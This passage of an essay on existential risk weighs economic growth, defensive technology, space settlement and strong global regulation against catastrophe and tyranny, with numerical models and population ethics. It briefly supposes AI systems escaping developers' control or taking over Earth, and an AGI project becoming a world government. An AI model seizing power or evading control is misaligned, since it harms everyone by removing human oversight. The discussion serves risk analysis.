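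Two centuries after the peak, the planner also has people consuming less than a tenth of what they could, although they are still more than four times as rich as they were at the peak. A society probably could not give up that much output without strict rules about what people may build and sell. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that their argument is not a case against regulation. They write that technological development lowers risk partly because it "hastens the day when regulation is severe". In their model, then, wealth gives people both a reason to regulate and the means to do it.

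Their more controversial conclusion is that faster growth shortens the perilous period if all the danger comes from having technologies, which continues for as long as people have them, and none from developing them, which happens once. In the simulation, leaping ten years ahead today would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. But if the danger comes from each new discovery, as in Bostrom's urn, faster growth only brings the same discoveries sooner, and stopping altogether would be safest.

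A newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that if some risky technology already exists, the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), very fast growth could still be worse than moderate growth if running many experiments at once makes each more dangerous. The paper's conclusion is a reason not to halt all technology, but it gives little reason to avoid controlling the few technologies that could end civilization.

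### Who would pay for the safety

Thorstad criticized an earlier version of the model because it made consumption the source of the danger. Most people who worry about existential risk fear engineered diseases and artificial intelligence, which become more dangerous as technology improves, whether or not people buy more. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the new equation meets this criticism, since technology now raises the risk directly. But Thorstad also doubts that people can always buy safety by spending more. They may need an invention that nobody has made, or the invention may itself be dangerous, as he thinks asteroid deflection would be. The new equation does not address this doubt, because in it a smaller x always makes people safer.

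His other objection is that the model describes the best possible policy, while real countries tend to leave one another to pay for global safety. The later model can be used to estimate how much this matters. Suppose ten equal countries each choose their own x, and each cares about its own people as much as the planner cares about everyone. Each country bears the full cost of its own precautions but gets only a tenth of the benefit. With the simulation's figures, the countries would begin taking precautions about 80 years later than the planner would. The risk would peak at about 0.9% a year, five times the peak under the planner, and humanity's chance of survival would fall from 65% to roughly 10%.

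So most of the safety that seems to come from wealth in this model actually comes from coordination. The ten countries have the same technology, tastes and concern for their citizens as the planner, and lack only a way to make one another pay for safety. A voluntary treaty might be enough if they could all verify and enforce it, but that would be a form of effective global regulation.

Rivalry could make things worse than this calculation suggests. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's paper from 2019, a commenter, Carl, argued that countries, however rich, may spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. More wealth can even make dangerous technology more tempting. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies competing to build artificial general intelligence.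 In their model, once the market is large enough, the companies race to build it even though they should expect success to leave them worse off.

There is some evidence that richer societies turn towards safety. Clancy suggests in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* that the sharp rise in research spending on alternative energy may be an example. But governments have paid for much of that research, and investors may simply have expected it to be profitable.

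Spending on other existential risks appears to be far below what people's own interests would justify. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the politician and economist Andrew Leigh, reports calculations by the economist Charles Jones about the danger from AI. In some of these calculations, spending 1% of GDP a year to reduce that danger is worthwhile even for people who place no value on future generations. In Jones's main calculation for such people, the justified spending is above 8% of GDP a year.

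Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about 100 million dollars specifically on reducing existential risk, or roughly a millionth of its GDP. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the effort, because it leaves out the cost of regulations and of measures aimed mainly at smaller disasters. Even if the true figure were a thousand times higher, it would be only about 0.1% of GDP.

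### Building defences before weapons

People might not need to restrain one another if they could make weapons harmless. In 2002 Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. The order in which technologies arrive matters, as well as which ones are eventually developed. A vaccine that can prevent a catastrophe if it arrives a year before an engineered virus may be useless if it arrives a year after.

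Aschenbrenner presents his first risk equation as a formal version of this idea. In that equation the risk falls only while safety output grows more than ε/β times as fast as consumption, which in his simulation means a third faster. But defence can improve every year and still lose in the end. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the risk at time t is

δ = (1 + t)^k ÷ (1 + t)^2,

where the top of the fraction is the growing danger of technology and the bottom is the growing strength of protection. If k is 0.5, the total risk over all time is finite and humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving indefinitely. If k is 1.5, the risk still falls every year, but so slowly that a catastrophe is certain eventually. Speeding up technology without speeding up protection could turn the first world into the second.

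Whether defensive technology can protect people depends heavily on the threat. Suppose each patient with a new airborne disease would normally infect three other people. If air filters and other equipment blocked more than two thirds of these infections, each patient would infect fewer than one person on average and the outbreak would die out. Equipment that blocked 90% of infections where it was installed would need to cover only about three quarters of the places where people meet, if the gaps were spread evenly. A country that installed none would still suffer an epidemic, but the disease would not spread far among its better protected neighbours. One careless state would therefore weaken this defence much less than it would weaken a ban on making the virus.

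The defence would also work against a disease that nobody had seen before, without police having to find whoever made it. But a disease as contagious as measles, with each patient normally infecting 12 others, would keep spreading even if the same equipment were everywhere. Germs that spread through food, water or insects would bypass the filters.

Nuclear weapons are much harder to defend against. A country that shot down 99% of a thousand incoming warheads would still suffer ten nuclear explosions. To have a 90% chance of stopping all thousand, it would need to miss, on average, no more than about one warhead in 9,500. The attacker could respond by building more warheads or decoys, probably for less than the defender would spend on interceptors. Shelters and stored food might still save civilization after such an attack, so defence can reduce the existential risk without protecting every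 city.

Bostrom accepts that there may never be a technology that protects people against nuclear weapons. If there never is, even a civilization that had discovered every useful defence would remain exposed to them. To replace regulation completely, defensive technology would have to work against every weapon able to end civilization, since a single exception could be enough. That makes it a poor replacement for all regulation, although it could greatly reduce the number of things that governments need to control.

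### Decentralised defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has made the best-known case for relying on defence. In his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he worried that AI could destroy humanity, but also that the people in charge of controlling it could become tyrants. He therefore wanted to speed up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them. He called this programme "d/acc", where the d can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential.

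His examples include better ventilation, rapid tests and vaccines, software that its makers can mathematically prove secure, and online tools that help readers judge disputed claims. He also includes local sources of power and communication that would keep working in a war. He thinks free societies do better where defence is easy, and mentions Switzerland, whose mountains helped it stay independent. Part of the appeal is that mountains protect good and bad governments alike, so nobody has to decide which ones deserve it.

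People have some reason to buy such defences for themselves, since a filter protects the people in the room and secure software protects the company that installs it. Private demand for other defences is weaker, and a company that develops a vaccine for a disease that doesn't yet exist may never sell a dose. In his lecture, Leigh argues that dangerous capabilities bring profit or military advantage to those who develop them, while much of the benefit of defence goes to rivals and to people not yet born. Governments would probably have to pay for many of the most important defences, though they could do that without policing the world.

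The harder problem is that very powerful AI might arrive before the defences are ready, a concern Buterin returned to in January 2025 in *d/acc: one year later*. He suggested making people who use or deploy AI legally liable for the harm it does. If that proved too weak, he was open to a worldwide "soft pause" that would cut the available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. AI chips might need fresh permission every week from several international bodies, which would have to approve all the chips or none. Such a system would be less intrusive than Bostrom's neck tags, and the all-or-nothing rule would make it harder to use against one country. But it would still be strong global regulation, which Buterin keeps in reserve in case decentralised defence is too slow.

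*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows how valuable extra time could be. The economist Li Gan models a company that divides its computing power between building better AI, researching safety and serving customers. He takes his starting figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose example puts the risk of losing control at 75% if the company develops AI at full speed. By the end of development, an unprotected system would be about 57 times as dangerous each month as the regulator allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times. Even if the company used all its computing power for this research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the full reduction would take about 17 months.

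The company could delay development to do safety research first, then follow its original schedule. In Gan's scenario this could cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, even if safety research were considerably less productive than he assumes. He warns that nobody has measured how productive it is, and his starting figures are guesses. The model accounts for rivals' behavior only by limiting the delay to 12 months so that they cannot catch up. A company that delayed voluntarily would have to trust its competitors to do the same, and without a rule binding them all, it might lose its lead and achieve nothing.

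A regulator has to do less to allow time for defences than to maintain a permanent ban. In Gan's scenario, a delay of a year or less could be enough, and the safety knowledge would keep protecting people afterwards. If good defences against all the most dangerous technologies could be built within a few years, humanity could manage with temporary controls. But it would need such controls again each time a new danger appeared before there was a defence against it.

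### Spreading out in space

Sagan thought that every surviving civilization would have to settle other worlds. According to *High risk, low reward*, Ćirković goes further and argues that settling space is the only viable way for humanity to survive in the long term. The argument resembles the case for keeping copies of an important document in different buildings, because one fire is unlikely to destroy them all.

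If each of m planets has an independent risk p of disaster in a century, and survivors can always resettle a lost planet, the chance of losing them all in the same century is p^m. Using Ord's estimate of natural risk, one in 10,000 per century, two self-sufficient planets would reduce the danger to one in 100 million. A second planet protects well against asteroids and supervolcanoes, which cannot strike two planets at once.

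But natural risk is a tiny part of Ord's total of one in six. If settlers eliminated it and the other dangers stayed the same every century, humanity's expected future of 500 years would grow by only about four months. Removing natural risk becomes much more valuable once people have controlled the risks from technology, because natural risk is then the main obstacle to lasting a million years. Space settlement would therefore help more after good regulation is in place than as a substitute for it.

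Man-made disasters can spread between planets. If Ord's one-in-six risk were independent on each planet, living on seven planets would bring the risk of losing them all below one in 95,000 per century. But if a tenth of that risk came from disasters that would strike every planet, the total could never fall below one in 60, however many planets people settled.

Thorstad thinks the most worrying dangers are of this shared kind. He doubts that a superintelligent machine that had taken over the Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". Terrorists who could kill everyone on Earth might also manage to send their germ to Mars. His argument is convincing for a hostile machine or a determined attacker, but less so for accidents. A journey to Mars takes months, so travellers infected with a fast-acting disease would fall ill on the way, and a self-sufficient colony could refuse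 to let them land.

Distance would offer more protection between the stars. If nothing can travel faster than light, as Ćirković notes, settlers may have years to prepare for a catastrophe that spreads from another system. A warning from the nearest star beyond the Sun would arrive in a little over four years, while an attack travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take about 42, leaving about 38 years to prepare. But as Thorstad objects, it will be thousands of years before people live around many stars, so this protection cannot end a time of perils soon.

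Even a Mars colony may take too long to build. No one has been to Mars yet, and a colony that depended on Earth for medicines or spare parts would die out soon after the people on Earth did. If a self-sufficient colony took 200 years to build, the chance of a catastrophe first would be about 31% at Ord's level of risk, the same as if humanity waited that long for Wendt's world state. Something else would have to protect humanity in the meantime.

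### Deudney's warning about war in space

Deudney, who proposed placing nuclear weapons under shared control, thinks settling space could make humanity less safe. In *Dark Skies* (2020), he argues that advocates of settlement have paid too little attention to war. Settlers able to deflect asteroids could use them as weapons. An asteroid 500 metres wide striking at 20 kilometres per second would release about 6,000 megatons of energy, about 400 times as much as the Castle Bravo bomb.

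Settlements would also be hard to govern. People on Mars would live under different conditions from people on Earth and might want independence. Neither side could easily inspect the other's laboratories or be sure what its spacecraft were carrying. A group that wanted to do forbidden research could move beyond the inspectors' reach. For these reasons Deudney would postpone large settlements and use space mainly to make Earth safer, for instance through arms control.

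His forecast is uncertain, since no such settlement exists. Distance might also reduce conflict, because planets would share no borders and would have little to gain from conquering one another. But states can attack out of fear as well as greed, and people on a planet that could be struck with little warning would have reason to fear their neighbours.

A small extension of the insurance model shows how the two effects might combine. Suppose that each planet has an independent one in six risk of destroying itself in a century, and that each also has a one in a thousand chance of starting a war that destroys all of them. The approximate risk per century is then

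(1/6)^m + m/1,000.

The risk is about 3% with two planets, 0.8% with three, and just under 0.5% with four. A fifth planet would raise it again, because it would add more danger of war than protection. Even with four planets, the risk would be about 450 times too high for a 90% chance of lasting a million years. To do better, the settlements would need a reliable way to prevent war among themselves. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on other planets, but it has no inspectors to enforce those bans across the solar system.

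### How the three compare

Wealth, defensive technology and space settlement could reduce risk more together than separately. Rich countries can afford vaccines, and a colony with good medicine is more likely to survive on its own. If each of the three independently cut a risk of one in six per century by 90%, the remaining risk would be about one in 6,000 per century. Humanity would then last about 600,000 years on average, with a 19% chance of lasting a million. That would be a very long future by most standards, but it requires large reductions from all three, and each is more likely to succeed with some regulation.

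| Route | Where it helps most | Main weakness | Regulation it probably still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth | Making people more willing to pay for safety | Countries leave the cost to one another, and the risk falls slowly | Agreements that share the cost and restrict the most dangerous technologies |
| Defensive technology | Diseases and computer attacks, where a few failures need not be fatal | Some weapons may have no defence, and others may arrive first | Temporary controls while people build the defences, and lasting ones where no defence exists |
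| Space settlement | Natural disasters, and accidents that stay on one planet | It takes a long time and offers little protection against hostile AI or war | Control of dangerous technology until settlements are self-sufficient, then arms control between them |

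## How strong global regulation could itself ruin the future

Wealth, defensive technology and space settlement would probably all need some regulation to support them. But an agency that could stop anyone on Earth from building a forbidden weapon might also be able to stop anyone from removing the agency. If the wrong people took control of it and kept that control, the result would be an existential catastrophe, even if the agency had prevented a different one.

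### Why a permanent tyranny counts

Ord uses "unrecoverable dystopia" for the kind of existential catastrophe that civilization survives. A tyranny that a few people impose on everyone else qualifies if it is worldwide and permanent. Nazi Germany killed about 25 million civilians, but other countries defeated it after twelve years. A world tyranny that lasted three centuries, about as long as the average empire in Ciliberti's data, would be appalling, but humanity might still recover from it.

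The economist Bryan Caplan suggests in "The totalitarian threat", his chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. Most people do survive totalitarian rule. Even in Cambodia, which had the highest death rate of any totalitarian state, three quarters of the population survived three years of Khmer Rouge rule. A permanent government could also be stifling without being cruel, and most people would presumably prefer that to death.

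The existential risk in a regulated world is the risk that somebody evades the regulator plus the risk that somebody captures it. For humanity to have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, this total can be only about one in ten million per year.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom gave the neck tags in his High-tech Panopticon the Orwellian name "freedom tags" to remind readers of all the ways a government could use them. People could take them off only in places with enough other sensors, which would include most buildings and cars. When "freedom officers" checked a suspicious recording, the system would blur intimate parts of the body, and it could hide faces and names until investigators needed them. The authorities would not have to break encrypted messages, because the cameras would record what people typed.

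Bostrom lists the dangers himself. Despots could use such a system to protect themselves from rebellion. An intolerant majority could impose its views on every part of life, and people with unpopular beliefs could no longer go unnoticed. People who knew everything was on record might become bland and cautious. A world government would reduce useful competition between states, and people might think it less legitimate because it was remote from them. It would also be a single point of failure. If a pernicious ideology or interest group captured it, the new rulers might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live.

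Bostrom also lists benefits of surveillance and global governance, including less crime, milder punishments, more trust between strangers and an end to wars between states. He writes that his paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance of these arguments". He claims only that the vulnerable world hypothesis adds a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, so a reader can agree with him and still reject the Panopticon. He thinks the strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis.

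Bostrom also admits that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, one superpower dominant enough to impose the necessary controls on everyone else would in theory be satisfactory. This is uncomfortable because, if preventing devastation were all that mattered, there would be no reason to prefer a legitimate regulator to a despotic one that was equally effective.

### Why earlier tyrannies ended

Totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the main ones were short-lived. Caplan asks whether they were bound to fail or the world was lucky. The Nazis lost power only because they lost a war. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and Communist rule was very secure while millions starved under them. Its weak point was succession. Reform came later, in better times, when new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth.

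In Caplan's account, a totalitarian party has trouble finding committed successors as long as freer countries exist. Its officials see that people abroad are richer and happier, and they lose faith. The party can close the borders, but then it cannot borrow foreign ideas, and it may fall so far behind that its neighbours can overthrow it at little risk. A totalitarian world state would escape this dilemma, because its officials would have no freer country to visit and it could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone.

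North Korea doesn't fit this account well. It has lasted since 1948 beside a South that became much richer and freer, and the Kim family has passed power from father to son twice. Nuclear weapons now protect it from its neighbours. Its survival suggests that a tyranny can last a long time even without controlling the whole world, which makes the danger look worse. But there is little evidence either way, and Caplan himself says that the collapse of the Soviet bloc basically counts as one observation.

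Caplan and Bostrom disagree about surveillance. Caplan thinks it would make dissent easier to root out but wouldn't help a regime last much longer. The Soviet government after Stalin kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and the real threat came from secret sceptics inside the party. He worries more about brain scans or genetic tests that could identify such sceptics, drugs that make people docile, and medicine that keeps a dictator alive indefinitely. But Bostrom's Panopticon would cover party officials too, and software that monitored all their private conversations might identify the next Gorbachev without a brain scan.

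Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan agrees that a world government would start out democratic, if one formed at all, perhaps growing out of regional unions like the European Union. But he sees at least a modest chance that it would later become totalitarian, with no free countries left outside it as a safety valve. He thinks it highly implausible that one country could use a breakthrough in artificial intelligence to subjugate the rest, because its monopoly on the technology would not last long enough.

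Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first project to build artificial general intelligence becomes a world government. If a private company built a system that obeyed the chief executive, autocracy would be likely. If the system followed the company's rules instead, autocracy would still be a major risk, because the chief executive might outwit the board or collude with it.

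Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate is 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25% if it falls to one. He admits that these are guesses, and they are hard to reconcile with his statement that a world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. If that means at least an even chance of a single world state, his overall estimate should be at least 12.5%.

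He therefore warns people who worry about catastrophes that movements demanding great sacrifices to escape a grave danger have often led to totalitarianism. He fears that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the excuse for a world government. He accepts that a small risk of tyranny would be the lesser evil if humanity were doomed without decisive action. So his warning depends on how large the other dangers are, which is the point in dispute.

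The legal scholar Ilya Somin favours globalization but objects to world government. In *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, Somin (2017) argues that people who don't defend national sovereignty also have reasons to oppose it. The Cato Institute's edition of the essay stresses that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet", and that voters, who already know too little about national politics, would know even less about a world government.

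Herb Kahler, a reader commenting on Caplan's summary of his chapter at Econlib (2005), thought that a world constitution planned in advance would be safer than an empire built by force. He also thought that a would-be world dictator would lack the usual excuse for emergency powers, a foreign enemy. Another reader replied that officials often ignore constitutions, and would do so more readily if nobody could leave. Dictators can also blame enemies at home, and a regulator whose job is to find the hidden members of the apocalyptic residual could always find more people to suspect.

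### Decay, stagnation and civil war

A global regulator could do great harm without becoming a tyranny. In his blog post *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson compares global governance with other systems that decay as they age. Large software systems become so tangled that programmers eventually discard them and start again. Legal systems grow more complex and harder to change, although rulers occasionally simplify them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. Industries seem to keep innovating when they have many firms, but much less when a few firms dominate or the same intrusive rules apply everywhere. Hanson blames strict regulation for making nuclear power expensive and limiting its growth.

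Hanson leaves open whether global governance would rot in the same way, and asks whether keeping it simple and modular would prevent it. The comparison with software is worrying because programmers can keep an old system running while they write a new one, whereas people who had to replace a failed world regulator might have to live without one for a while.

In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson worries about a world government that works too well. He thinks one of any existing kind would probably not last long. But he has proposed a new kind, futarchy, in which people choose goals and use betting markets to find the policies most likely to achieve them. A world futarchy set up to preserve itself and please its residents might do both so well that no rival could arise, even if humanity, though comfortable, was shrinking towards extinction.

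An overcautious regulator might also block inventions that would have saved people. Research on making vaccines faster may also help people make pathogens, and an official who wrongly allows it will probably get more blame than one who wrongly forbids it. Some defenders of rapid progress argue that if every dangerous invention has an antidote, people should invent as much as they can at once, so that the antidote is more likely to arrive in time.

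Inventions arriving in groups may only slightly improve the chance of having an antidote in time. Suppose a hundred inventions arrive in random order, and one is a weapon and another its antidote. If they arrive one at a time, the antidote has a 50% chance of coming before the weapon. If they arrive ten at a time, the chance that it comes before or with the weapon is still only 54.5%. But stopping all invention would itself be an existential catastrophe. Humanity might last a million years on average at Ord's estimate of natural risk, but it would lose most of what it could have achieved.

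People would also have strong reasons to fight for control of the regulator. If it held the world's only nuclear weapons, as Bostrom allows, each faction would fear that another might seize them first. A world without rival states could still have terrible civil wars. The Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China killed at least 20 million people.

The regulator might develop forbidden weapons itself to stay ahead of rebels. The Panopticon would also connect an AI that monitored everyone to an armed police force. If Barnett and Scher are right that developers have no robust way to control the AI systems they are building, this could be one of the most dangerous machines anyone could make.

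A tyranny might also be bad at the task that justified creating it. Caplan observes that people in a totalitarian state are afraid to report bad news, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But such governments can succeed at tasks they take seriously and can achieve by brute force, as Stalin's did when he made the atomic bomb his first priority.

### Deudney's alternative

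Deudney's plan for shared control of nuclear weapons without a world state rests on a broader theory of power. In his book *Bounding Power*, he argues that people have as much to fear from unlimited government as from no government, and that republican institutions can protect them from both. One of his models is the United States between 1787 and the Civil War, when the states kept their own militias and most of their powers, and the constitution divided the common government so that nobody could easily dominate the others.

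The American model broke down in December 1860, when the southern states began to leave the union. The war that brought them back killed more than 600,000 soldiers and left a stronger central government.

Shared control also suits some tasks much better than others. If five authorities have to agree before anyone can launch a nuclear weapon, a disagreement prevents the launch, which is the safe result. The same requirement may keep the police from stopping somebody who is about to release a virus. Deudney's proposal is therefore more promising against war between great powers than against lone attackers.

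It is also closer to what most scholars want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* reports that almost no one in the main academic debates supports a coercive, centralized world state. But Caplan's fear is still hard to dismiss, because he expects gradual centralization whatever the founders intended.

### Weighing catastrophe against capture

In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* (2008), Hughes concedes that government has risks but replies that "there are also risks of anarchy". A simple model with invented numbers shows how to compare them. Suppose that without regulation the annual risk of existential catastrophe is 0.2%, so humanity lasts 500 years on average. Strong regulation cuts this to 0.001%, but somebody may capture the regulator irreversibly, with an annual probability c. The average time before either a catastrophe or a capture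 is then

1/(0.00001 + c) years.

If c is 0.05%, this comes to about 2,000 years. The table shows the results for other values.

| Annual risk of capture | Average time before catastrophe or capture | Chance of avoiding both for 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 50,000 years | 98% |
| 0.01% | 9,100 years | 90% |
| 0.05% | 2,000 years | 60% |
| 0.1% | 990 years | 36% |
| 0.199% | 500 years | 14% |
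| 0.3% | 330 years | 5% |

Regulation no longer lowers the total risk if the capture risk reaches 0.199% a year, or about 18% per century, because the total is then 0.2% a year, the same as without regulation. Caplan's estimate of 25% over a thousand years is equivalent to a constant risk of about 0.03% a year, well below that level. But the yearly risk could be higher once a world state existed, since part of the thousand years might pass before the world united.

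At a capture risk of 0.05%, the regulator roughly quadruples the expected length of a free future, but 98% of futures with the regulator end in tyranny. Whether regulation is worthwhile therefore depends on how bad the tyranny is. The calculations so far assume it is as bad as extinction, and on that assumption regulation adds about 1,460 good years on average. The gain would disappear if the tyranny were bad enough to cancel out 1,490 good years.

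A much smaller risk of capture could outweigh the benefits of regulation if the resulting tyranny were very long. If it lasted a million years, and each year were as bad as an ordinary year is good, regulation would be worthwhile only if the risk of capture were below about one in a million a year. But a higher risk would be acceptable if people could live tolerably under the captured regulator, or overthrow it after a century or two.

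If good global regulation could last forever, so could a global tyranny. An AI that could keep an honest regulator faithful to its constitution for a million years could also keep a tyrant in power for as long. Without such technology, both would probably collapse eventually, as empires have.

Once regulation has removed most of the original danger, giving the regulator more power may add more risk than it removes. Suppose that inspections of a few materials and laboratories cut the risk of catastrophe only to 0.03% a year, but carried a capture risk of 0.005% a year. Humanity would have about 2,900 years on average before either happened, compared with about 2,000 under the stronger regulator.

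### Safeguards

Any safeguard against capture must leave the regulator able to do its job. In the earlier example with 80 attempted attacks a year, that means keeping each attempt's chance of success to at most 1.25 in a billion.

One safeguard is to give the regulator a narrow mandate. Bostrom's argument supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and to settle disputes between states that could otherwise end in devastation. The regulator would have no power over religion, taxes or most crime. This limit could work for nuclear weapons, because inspectors who track uranium learn little about anyone's opinions. It would be much weaker if people could make the forbidden weapon at home, because the police would have to monitor every home, and the recordings would also show who was planning a protest.

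A more limited version of the Panopticon would tag only "individuals of heightened concern". Most people would keep their privacy, but the list would have to be almost perfect. If it missed one in a thousand of the 8,000 would-be attackers, the eight it missed would pose the same 0.8% annual risk as the eight in the earlier example of a country without controls.

Dividing power among several bodies makes both capture and action harder. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a faction has an independent 10% chance of capturing each of five bodies, and that each body independently refuses 1% of justified requests to stop an attack. If all five must agree, the faction has only a one in 100,000 chance of controlling the system, but the system will block 4.9% of justified requests. If any three are enough, the system will block only about one in 100,000 justified requests, but the faction's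 chance of control rises to about one in 117.

Even the lower refusal rate is nearly 8,000 times the permitted failure rate. Some barriers, such as checks on DNA orders, would therefore have to work without the council's permission. The bodies might also not be independent, since one political movement or a flaw in software they all used could compromise several at once.

Somebody also has to watch the officials. In the Panopticon, software and human supervisors monitor the freedom officers. Bostrom adds that a hundred randomly chosen citizens could view each suspicious recording, with names and faces removed, and the authorities would receive it only if at least ten thought it deserved investigation. If a fifth of the population could recognize a real plot, such a jury would miss it about once in 430 cases. If 15% of people wanted to harass a minority whose customs were recognizable on the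 recordings, they would get the ten votes they needed more than 90% of the time.

Nielsen asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would suppress catastrophic risks and leave people at least as free as they are today. He has no design yet, but he is encouraged that most existing surveillance systems have little outside oversight and often no effective competition, because this leaves obvious improvements to try. He also notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most citizens, yet seems to do much less harm. But Apple has competitors, must obey courts and cannot imprison anyone, while a world regulator might have no competitor and no independent court above it.

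Keeping the strongest powers in reserve would spare people constant surveillance, but Bostrom calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism", because somebody could switch it on at any time. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who warns that even a surveillance system that officials had used scrupulously for years would be hard to dismantle and could fall into the wrong hands. If governments activated the system once every twenty years on average, and refused to switch it off after one activation in a hundred, that alone would create a 0.05% risk of capture each year. A system kept in reserve would also be useless against an attack that came without warning.

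A right of exit would restore what Caplan and Somin most fear losing, but a country completely outside the system could shelter the people the regulation was meant to stop. A compromise would let countries differ in everything except the ban and the inspections. People could still leave a bad government for a better one, and officials could still see how others lived. Caplan's low estimate of the risk in a world that keeps its many countries, 0.1%, gives the compromise some support, although he did not consider such a world under one powerful inspectorate. But countries strong enough to resist a corrupt inspectorate might also be able to expel an honest one.

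Expiry dates make members decide whether to renew the regulator's powers while members are still free to refuse. They offer little protection once the regulator has been captured. The Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, was set to expire after four years. By 1937 the parliament contained only his supporters, and they renewed the act. Expiry dates can also interrupt control of weapons. If the members voted every 25 years and failed to agree one time in twenty, control would lapse about once every 500 years, and people would still know how to make the weapons.

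A limited term makes more sense if the danger is temporary. In the model above, an unregulated world has a 33% chance of catastrophe over 200 years, while a regulated one has about a 10% chance of either catastrophe or capture. Regulation would be worth the risk for those two centuries, provided people could still shut the regulator down at the end.

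## What would make a long future good

Regulation that prevents catastrophe could make the future longer without making it better, because it does not determine what people do with the extra time. A world in which nobody can build a doomsday weapon could still be cruel or poor.

### Length and quality

The expected value of the future is the sum

V = S_1 × v_1 + S_2 × v_2 + S_3 × v_3 + ...,

where S_n is the chance that humanity completes century n, and v_n is the value of life in that century. A century worth zero is no better and no worse than one in which nobody exists.

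Regulation that prevents catastrophes raises every S. In Thorstad's models, v stays constant or grows, so more safety is always good. But if life were bad on balance, more safety would be harmful. If every century is worth −1, the future is worth −5 at a risk of one in six per century and −999 at a risk of one in a thousand, because the misery can be expected to last about 200 times as long.

Nobody knows in advance whether a long future will be good or bad. Suppose every century will be worth 1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, and the risk of extinction per century is r. The expected value of the future is then (2p − 1)(1 − r)/r, so lowering r increases it only if p is above a half. If bad futures would be three times as bad as good ones are good, p would have to be above three quarters.

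Bad centuries may also lead to better ones. Suppose the next ten centuries are worth −1 each and all later ones are worth 1 each. If the risk of extinction is one in six per century, the future is worth about −3.4, because humanity will probably not survive to see the improvement. If the risk is one in a thousand, the future is worth about 979. A bad present is therefore a weak argument against a long future, unless people will never be able to improve conditions.

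### What makes a life go well

*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, describes three main accounts of wellbeing. On hedonism, only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter. On preference-satisfaction views, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. On objective-list views, things such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty also make a life better in themselves.

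These accounts rarely conflict today, because health, money and education usually make people better off on all three. They could conflict sharply if people learned to design new minds. A civilization might fill whole planets with machines that feel constant bliss but have no friends, knowledge or freedom. A hedonist could think this nearly the best possible use of a planet, while someone who thinks those other goods also matter in themselves could think it a nearly total waste. People might also engineer their descendants to want very little, so that everyone got what they wanted even in a dismal world.

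A regulator can ban engineered plagues without choosing between these accounts, since dying of a plague is bad under all of them. It would have to choose if it also decided which minds people may create.

### How lives add up

A long future would contain far more people than a short one, and philosophers disagree about whether that makes it better. Suppose ten people are alive now, each with a lifetime welfare of 8, where zero is a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding. In the short future, nobody comes after them, while in the long future, 90 more people live, each with a welfare of 4.

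| View | What it compares | Short future | Long future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | The sum of everyone's welfare | 80 | 440 |
| Average | The sum divided by the number of people | 8 | 4.4 |
| Critical level of 5 | The sum of each person's welfare minus 5 | 30 | −60 |

The long future harms nobody, and all 90 newcomers have lives worth living. Yet it is better only on the total view.

The total view has a well-known drawback. It implies that a population of 4,401 people whose lives are barely worth living, at 0.1 each, would be slightly better than the long future in the table. A large enough population of such people would be better than any given number of excellent lives. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

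Mogensen (2023) explains in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the average view has stranger results, because the average includes everyone who has ever lived, and perhaps animals too. Suppose that 1,000 wild animals had already lived, with a welfare of −1 each. The long future would then be better than the short one, with an average of −0.51 rather than −0.91. But adding 90 people with miserable lives, at −0.5 each, would also count as an improvement, because it would raise the average from −0.91 to −0.88. Mogensen thinks most wild animals may in fact have bad lives, partly because many species produce far more young than can survive.

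A critical level avoids the repugnant conclusion by counting lives below the threshold as making the world worse, even if the people living them are glad to be alive. This matters for imagined futures such as Hanson's economy of copied minds, most of which exist for only minutes or hours to do a single task. On the total view, such an economy could be wonderful if its vast number of lives were all pleasant, but with a high enough critical level it would be a moral catastrophe.

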